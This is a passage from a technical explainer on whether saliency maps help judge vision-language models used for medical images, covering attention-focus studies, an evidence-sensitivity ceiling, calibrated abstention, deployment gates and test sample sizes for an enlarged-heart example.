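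- the answers with counterfactual edits and control edits

The maps from other patients matter because they look as professional as the real ones. If they raise trust as much as the real maps do, people are responding to the presence of a map rather than its content.

Participants would decide whether to accept each answer or refer the case, without knowing which answers were wrong. They would also predict how the model would answer if the heart shrank or the marker disappeared, and say which of the two models they would use. The researchers would report trust, accuracy on right answers and detection of wrong ones separately. They would conclude that the maps helped if people with real maps referred more of the wrong answers without referring more of the right ones.

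Testing whether maps help people catch wrong answers would take more participants than most existing studies had. Suppose participants catch 30 per cent of wrong answers without a map and 40 per cent with one. If each person judged a single wrong answer, the study would need roughly 360 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several cases would reduce that number.

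Participants would also need time to learn. Kim and colleagues' Grad-CAM sessions lasted 6.9 minutes on average, and Colin and colleagues' sessions took about five to eight minutes. A developer who works with one model for months may learn to ignore its misleading highlights, so the study should test people again after several weeks of practice.

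## What a map can add to a rule for answering, abstaining or deploying

Software can use a map without anyone looking at it, by reducing the map to a number, such as how concentrated the highlight is, and withholding the answer when that number is too low. This would help with individual answers if wrong answers tended to have different maps from right ones. To catch a model that ignores the evidence in an image, the number would also have to change when that evidence is removed.

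### Do right answers have more focused maps?

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tests the impression that attention concentrated on one small area signals confidence and scattered attention signals confusion. The study used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

For each answer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer words and rescaled it to add up to 1 across the image. They measured focus in two ways. One was the spatial entropy,

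H = −Σ_s m_s log m_s

where m_s is the share of attention on patch s. The entropy is zero if all the attention is on one patch and highest if it is spread evenly. The other was the number of separate clusters among the most-attended patches, minus one.

Neither measure was related to whether the answer was right. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the cluster count (95 per cent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for the entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). The questions mix object recognition, counting, spatial relations and open-ended description, so a relation within one type could have disappeared in the total. But focus did no better on POPE alone, which has only one type of question. The table gives the AUROC for POPE, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

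| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier reading an internal vector | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Attention contains some information about whether an answer is correct. Mann and colleagues trained a supervised classifier on the attention in all 32 layers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725. But the sharpness that a viewer would notice does not carry that information. Mann and colleagues advise against using attention heuristics to trigger abstention, and recommend the hidden-state probe, the classifier in the last row of the table.

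The probe's best figures should also be read with some caution. If the usual fifth of the 1,000 POPE questions was used for the final test, the 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5 was measured on about 200 answers. PaliGemma's probe did worse than the model's own answer probability on two other benchmarks (0.795 against 0.892, and 0.806 against 0.859). A probe also needs labelled answers for training and access to the model's internals.

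*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations and confidence intervals for the same number of questions. Several people worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent confirmation. The papers also differ on one result, the AUROC of PaliGemma's probe on LLaVA-Bench, which is 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other.

Entropy and cluster counts do not depend on where the attention falls, so a map concentrated on an "R" in the corner of an X-ray gets the same score as one equally concentrated on the heart. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined location, using photographs in which people had boxed the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers of several models, the boxed patches received more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model attended to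 the right place but named a "nano receiver", probably because that phrase often appears with the brand name "logitech" in text.

A model can therefore attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly. The amount of attention on the evidence might still differ somewhat between right and wrong answers, and a rule could use that difference if it proved reliable. Liu and colleagues instead highlighted the most-attended region on the image and gave the result back to the model, which they report improved accuracy across several model families. A map can improve a model's answers this way without showing which of them are right.

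These experiments all used attention maps. They do not show how well Grad-CAM or occlusion maps would predict correctness.

### A ceiling for every rule

Measuring the use of evidence requires a different metric, the Evidence Sensitivity Gap between erased and control images. Gurram proves that this gap has an upper bound for any rule, including one based on a map score.

Let S be everything the rule uses, such as a map score. Let P_E(s) be the probability of the value s on erased images and P_C(s) its probability on control images. For each value, the rule denies or refers with some probability d(s) between 0 and 1. Its gap is then

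ESG = Σ_s d(s) × (P_E(s) − P_C(s))

To make this sum as large as possible, the rule should set d(s) to 1 wherever P_E(s) is larger than P_C(s), and to 0 everywhere else. The largest possible gap is therefore

TV = Σ_s max(0, P_E(s) − P_C(s))

This is the total-variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a continuous score, an integral replaces the sum. Gurram derives the same result from the data-processing inequality, which implies that no processing of S can make the two kinds of image easier to tell apart.

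Suppose software sorts map scores into three bins:

| Map score | Erased images | Control images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Referring every case with a low score gives a gap of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10, and referring the middle bin as well gives 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.10. No other rule based on these bins can have a larger gap, whether it uses a threshold, a neural network or random choice. The commercial models that Gurram tested had gaps of at least 0.269 without any map score.

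A rule can also combine the map score with the model's answer and its probability. The combination's ceiling is at least as high as that of any of its parts, but adding the map raises the ceiling only if the map score still differs between erased and control images when the answer and probability are the same. A developer should measure this difference before adding a map to a rule.

Measuring the difference between the two distributions on one set of images can produce a false success, because with many narrow bins and few images they will look different by chance. A safer method is to choose a cut-off on some images and apply it to others. The share of erased images it flags, minus the share of control images it flags, estimates a gap that a rule can achieve, so the true ceiling is at least as high as that gap.

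Gurram did this by applying classifiers to a model's internal vectors, comparing erased images with images edited in a ring around the lesion. For the untrained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, the classifiers reached a gap of about 0.55 with LaMa edits. The gap for the model's own answers was only 0.02, although that figure comes from 54 cases. After an early stage of Gurram's training, the answers had a gap of 0.65, about the same as the classifiers. The untrained model's internal vectors evidently contained a difference that hardly affected its answers.

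Gurram did not measure the distance for a saliency map. A map computed from the image could in principle separate the two kinds of image well, so the theorem does not imply that a map score must fail. But if the scores overlap as much as they do in the table, the theorem implies that no rule can make up for the overlap.

### Earning a better score by referring everyone

A rule can look much better without making any more use of the evidence. Gurram scores each response by its assumed clinical value. A correct answer gains 1 point, and claiming a lesion that is no longer there loses 2. Referring a patient gains 0.5 if the lesion is gone, because it avoids a false claim, but loses 0.3 if the lesion is intact.

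With equal numbers of erased and control images, a rule that always claims the lesion averages (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. A rule that always refers averages (0.5 − 0.3)/2 = +0.1. Both have a gap of 0. Applying the same points to the three bins, and leaving out Gurram's bonus for locating a lesion, gives:

| Rule | Average points | ESG |
|---|---|---|
| Always claim | −0.500 | 0 |
| Refer low scores, claim the rest | −0.135 | 0.10 |
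| Refer low and middle scores, claim the rest | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Always refer | 0.100 | 0 |

The average score rises with every extra referral, and the best rule in the table ignores the map. On Gurram's full test, always referring scored 0.110, more than four of the six open models. A hospital that compares rules by average score alone could therefore mistake a rule that refers more often for one that uses the image better. These scores depend on the point values Gurram chose. If each referral lost 0.3 points, always referring would score −0.300.

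Gurram screened 270 rules for ones that improved both measures, using validation cases split into two halves. To pass, a rule had to raise the average points by at least 0.03 and the gap by at least 0.02 on one half, while keeping nearly the same accuracy on images with a lesion and adding few false claims on healthy images. It then had to meet the same criteria on the other half.

The first 128 rules combined outputs that Gurram had already stored, including those from a lesion segmenter and a program that erased the claimed region and repeated the question. Nineteen of the rules passed on the first half of the cases, but none passed on the second half. The apparent successes probably came from trying so many rules on the same cases.

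The other 142 rules could also use new evidence, such as answers to mirrored and cropped copies of the image, a close-up of the claimed region, and a second vision-language model. None passed even on the first half. On images edited with TELEA, some raised the average points from 0.444 to as much as 0.686 by referring or abstaining more often, but their gaps stayed between 0.55 and 0.61, compared with 0.600 for the unaltered model.

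Gurram describes this as consistent with the ceiling, which is fair, but the ceiling isn't the only possible explanation. New evidence can raise the ceiling, so these rules could have succeeded. A larger validation set might also have revealed small gains. None of the signals was a saliency map, so the screening doesn't rule out that a map would help. It does show how a developer who tried many map scores on one set of cases could pick the best one and then see it fail on the next set.

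### Abstaining with a guaranteed error rate

Abstention rules based on conformal prediction can use any score safely, even a poor one. Conformal prediction is a set of statistical methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to vision-language models in a method called Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition (BCEA), which can assert a claim, abstain, or look at the image again before deciding.

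BCEA scores a claim such as "there is a dog" by how much the image supports it. If ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the claim's tokens, the score is

score = ℓ(with the image) − ℓ(with a blank image)

A claim scores near zero if it is just as probable when the image is replaced with a black one. A related score, like an occlusion test, blacks out only one region. For one true claim, blacking out the whole image lowered ℓ by 1.6 and blacking out only the object lowered it by 1.4, so most of the support came from the object's pixels.

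The blank-image score is much less useful for claims about position. Removing the picture lowers the probability of "A is left of B" and "A is right of B" by similar amounts, and the score's AUROC for such claims was 0.574. Comparing the image with its mirror image, which makes a correct left-right claim false, raised the AUROC to 0.765. Turning the image upside down for claims about above and below did not work at all, probably because the model handles upside-down scenes badly. Each type of claim therefore needs an edit that has been tested on that type.

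If a score is borderline, BCEA enlarges five parts of the image and uses the highest ℓ from any view. It sets the threshold as follows:

1. Fix the scoring method, the crops, the borderline range and a list of possible thresholds before looking at any calibration data.
2. Score a set of claims that people have already labelled as true or false.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted claims and the false ones among them, and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
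4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. If there is none, abstain from every claim.

Because the method tries many thresholds, each must meet a stricter confidence level. Xu and colleagues allow a 10 per cent chance overall that the certificate is wrong. If they divide that evenly among 17 thresholds, certifying an error rate of 10 per cent takes at least 49 accepted claims without a mistake. If they also choose among seven borderline ranges, there are 119 combinations and the minimum rises to 68. Every extra option a developer tries, including another map score, increases the number of labelled cases needed.

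The table shows the percentage of claims that LLaVA-1.5 could assert with a certificate. Xu and colleagues used 3,000 claims about whether an object was present, half of them true by design:

| Target error rate | No second look | Second look at every claim | Second look at borderline claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| 10% | 23 | 22 | 32 |
| 20% | 28 | 41 | 42 |

Looking again improves results at the looser targets but worsens them at the 5 per cent target, partly because choosing the borderline range uses up some of the confidence. Even the best result at the 10 per cent target leaves two-thirds of the claims unanswered.

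Calibration also has to include the second look. Taking the highest value from several views can raise a claim's score but never lower it, and it raises the scores of false claims too. When Xu and colleagues kept the threshold from before the second look, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires calibration claims and future claims to be independent draws from the same population. Several claims about one image are not independent, so Xu and colleagues used one claim per image for the certified results. A new scanner or a different mix of patients would change the population, and the certificate would no longer apply.

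The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all the claims a model asserts. A medical model could meet a target of 10 per cent while being wrong in 2 per cent of its answers about pneumonia and 30 per cent of those about a collapsed lung, if it answered far more questions about pneumonia.

The proof holds even if the score is unfaithful or uninformative. A developer could use the share of a Grad-CAM map that falls on the heart as the score, and the certificate would remain valid. If that score were useless, few or no thresholds would pass and the model would abstain from most questions. A calibrated rule is therefore a relatively safe way to try out a map score, which is worth including if it lets the model answer more questions at the same guaranteed error rate.

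Developers could also use a map to choose which parts of an image the model examines again. Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed crops with the five crops that CLIP rated as most similar to the object's name. The score's AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.882, and the share of claims asserted at a 10 per cent target rose from 33 to 37 per cent, though without the strict certificate. The benefit was largest for small objects, which a fixed grid often cuts off. A saliency map might serve the same purpose, provided the developer fixes the crop-selection method in advance.

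A certificate of this kind covers whether the model's answers are correct, not what evidence the model uses. If pacemakers and enlarged hearts usually appear together in the calibration data, a model that relies only on pacemakers to identify enlarged hearts can have a low error rate and pass. At a hospital where many patients with pacemakers have hearts of normal size, the same model would make more mistakes, and the certificate would no longer apply.

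### Visual sensitivity as one signal among several

An abstention rule can also use the result of an intervention on the current case. Zhang tried this with the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI), which measures how much blurring the image changes the model's word probabilities. The idea is that an answer that barely depends on the image is more likely to be wrong.

Zhang compared signals on 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The probability of the model's answer was the best signal in 10, a sum of several signals that included the VSI in 7, and the VSI alone in 1. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMVP, a set of questions about visual details, adding the VSI for the relevant region to the VSI for the whole image gave an AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.496 for the answer probability. For LLaVA-NeXT on POPE, the answer probability had an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.541 for the regional VSI.

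The relation between VSI and error can reverse from one benchmark to another. With Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, 10.5 per cent of the answers in the lowest fifth by VSI were wrong, and none in the highest fifth were. On MMVP, the error rate was 15 per cent in the lowest fifth and 25 per cent in the highest, so a rule that withheld the answers with the lowest VSI would have withheld the more accurate ones. Zhang suggests that questions that depend most on the image may also be harder. A hospital would therefore have to calibrate the VSI for its own model and type of question.

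Combined signals may have done better in some cases by chance, because Zhang picked the best signal for each combination after computing them all, sometimes on fewer than 100 answers. The performance of the baseline, answer probability, also varies between studies. For LLaVA-1.5, Zhang reports an AUROC of 0.796 on POPE, while Mann and colleagues report 0.541 on the benchmark's hardest questions. A new signal that easily beats this baseline in one study might not beat it in another.

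### Thresholds that no other score can offset

A decision about a whole system usually involves several measures, and averaging them can hide a serious failure. Suppose a hospital scores two models from 0 to 1 on accuracy, on how well their maps match the heart, and on the Evidence Sensitivity Gap. One model gets 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, an average of 0.70. The other gets 0.85, 0.60 and 0.60, an average of 0.68. The first model has the higher average, although its answers barely depend on the evidence. Requiring a gap of at least 0.50 would exclude it regardless of its map score.

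In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) uses required thresholds of this kind in a comparison of six small image classifiers for driver monitoring, which judge whether a driver's eyes are open. The study shows how such a rule works, but the classifiers take no text, so it provides no evidence about vision-language models.

Each classifier had to meet three requirements:

- Its compiled version had to give almost exactly the same outputs as the original.
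- In 95 per cent of runs on a small Nvidia computer, it had to process a pair of eyes within 33.3 milliseconds.
- Under each of 21 image distortions, such as noise and motion blur, it had to recognize at least half of the open-eye frames and half of the blink frames.

Each requirement is a gate with a value of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A classifier is eligible only if

gate for outputs × gate for speed × gate for errors = 1

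so one failure makes the product zero. Two classifiers were fast enough, but none met the requirement on errors. The rule therefore selected no model. An ordinary ranking would still have named a winner, and on clean images from the original dataset all six looked excellent, with scores (Macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.957 to 0.979.

The result depends on the thresholds. Recognizing half of the blinks is a lenient requirement for a safety system, and Florez-Zela presents it as a way to compare models, not as a safety standard. But a model had to pass under all 21 distortions, including severe noise that may be rare in a real car. Florez-Zela fixed the threshold on errors before the final comparison, so it could not be adjusted until a model passed.

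Florez-Zela also computed RISE saliency maps and tested their faithfulness, but did not use the results in the gates. This was sensible, partly because the faithfulness test often gave no valid result. The insertion test divides by the difference between the classifier's score for the image and its score for a degraded version, and the study discards cases where that difference is too small. For one classifier, only 17.6 per cent of cases remained, so a gate based on this test would have depended on a small and unusual subset of the images.

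Maps can be useful even when they aren't part of the rule. If a model makes too many errors under motion blur to be deployed, its developer can look at its maps to find out why. But the model still fails however convincing its maps are, and an odd map is grounds for rejecting a model only after a further test.

Findings with different consequences should have separate thresholds. A minimum detection rate for each finding would have ruled out using Gurram's own model to detect collapsed lungs, despite its large average gap.

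### How many cases a decision about a system needs

Suppose a developer shrinks the heart on X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and a radiologist confirms that each edited heart looks normal. A failure is an answer that remains "yes". If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

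p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 cases and no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 13.9 per cent. A model that fails on one patient in eight would still have about a 7 per cent chance of passing all 20. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent takes 59 cases without a failure. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299 cases without a failure, or 473 with one failure.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2 per cent would fail at least once in 299 cases about 45 per cent of the time. A hospital can avoid this by planning a larger test that allows a few failures, if it fixes the number allowed beforehand.

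A pass is weaker evidence when a developer has tested several versions of a model. A model with a failure rate of 13.9 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 20 test cases without a failure. If the developer tries ten equally bad versions on separate sets of 20, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. The final test therefore needs fresh cases and a single version chosen beforehand.

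The cases also have to come from a random sample of the patients the hospital expects, with no more than one case per patient. This conflicts with using maps for inspection, because a developer looking for faults will pick X-rays with odd maps, and the failure rate on those X-rays is not the failure rate in the clinic.

Maps can still help with sampling if the developer keeps track of how common each kind of map is. Suppose 10 per cent of X-rays have an odd map, according to a definition fixed in advance. The developer tests 300 random X-rays with odd maps and 300 with ordinary ones, and finds 30 failures in the first group and 3 in the second. The estimated overall rate is

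0.10 × (30/300) + 0.90 × (3/300) = 0.019

or 1.9 per cent. Simply dividing 33 failures by 600 cases would give 5.5 per cent, which is far too high. The weighted estimate is valid even if the maps are unfaithful. If odd maps do go with failures, the developer also gets more failures to study from the same number of X-rays.

### A procedure for the enlarged heart

A hospital could combine these methods so that maps choose what to test, edits measure whether the model uses the evidence, and a rule fixed in advance makes the decision. For the question "Is the heart enlarged?", the procedure could run as follows:

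1. **Write the rule.** The hospital decides which patients and scanners the model will cover. It sets a minimum accuracy, a minimum Evidence Sensitivity Gap and a maximum failure rate on edited images, and fixes the number of cases. The rule states that the hospital will deploy no model if none meets every threshold.
2. **Use maps to find suspects.** On a separate development set, the developer draws maps for "yes" and "no", including cases the model got wrong. Highlights on a pacemaker, a corner marker or the edge of the film go on a list of possible shortcuts. Known shortcuts go on the list even if no map highlights them.
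3. **Test each suspect.** The developer removes the pacemaker or marker from some X-rays and adds it to others, with control edits of the same size. In further X-rays, the developer shrinks or enlarges the heart, and a radiologist checks the results without knowing which images are edited. If the answers follow a shortcut, the developer changes the model and repeats the tests.
4. **Freeze the model and measure it.** The hospital draws new patients at random and runs the heart edits and their controls. It compares the confidence limits, rather than the estimates themselves, with the thresholds in the rule.
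5. **Calibrate abstention.** On another set of labelled X-rays from the same population, the hospital sets the threshold below which the model refers a case. It can include a map score if earlier tests showed that the score lets the model answer more cases at the same error rate.
6. **Keep the rule in use.** Clinicians can always refer a case themselves, but a reassuring map cannot turn a referral into an answer. Staff record odd maps as suspects for the next round of tests. If the supplier changes the model or the hospital replaces its scanner, the hospital repeats the measurement and the calibration before relying on the answers again.
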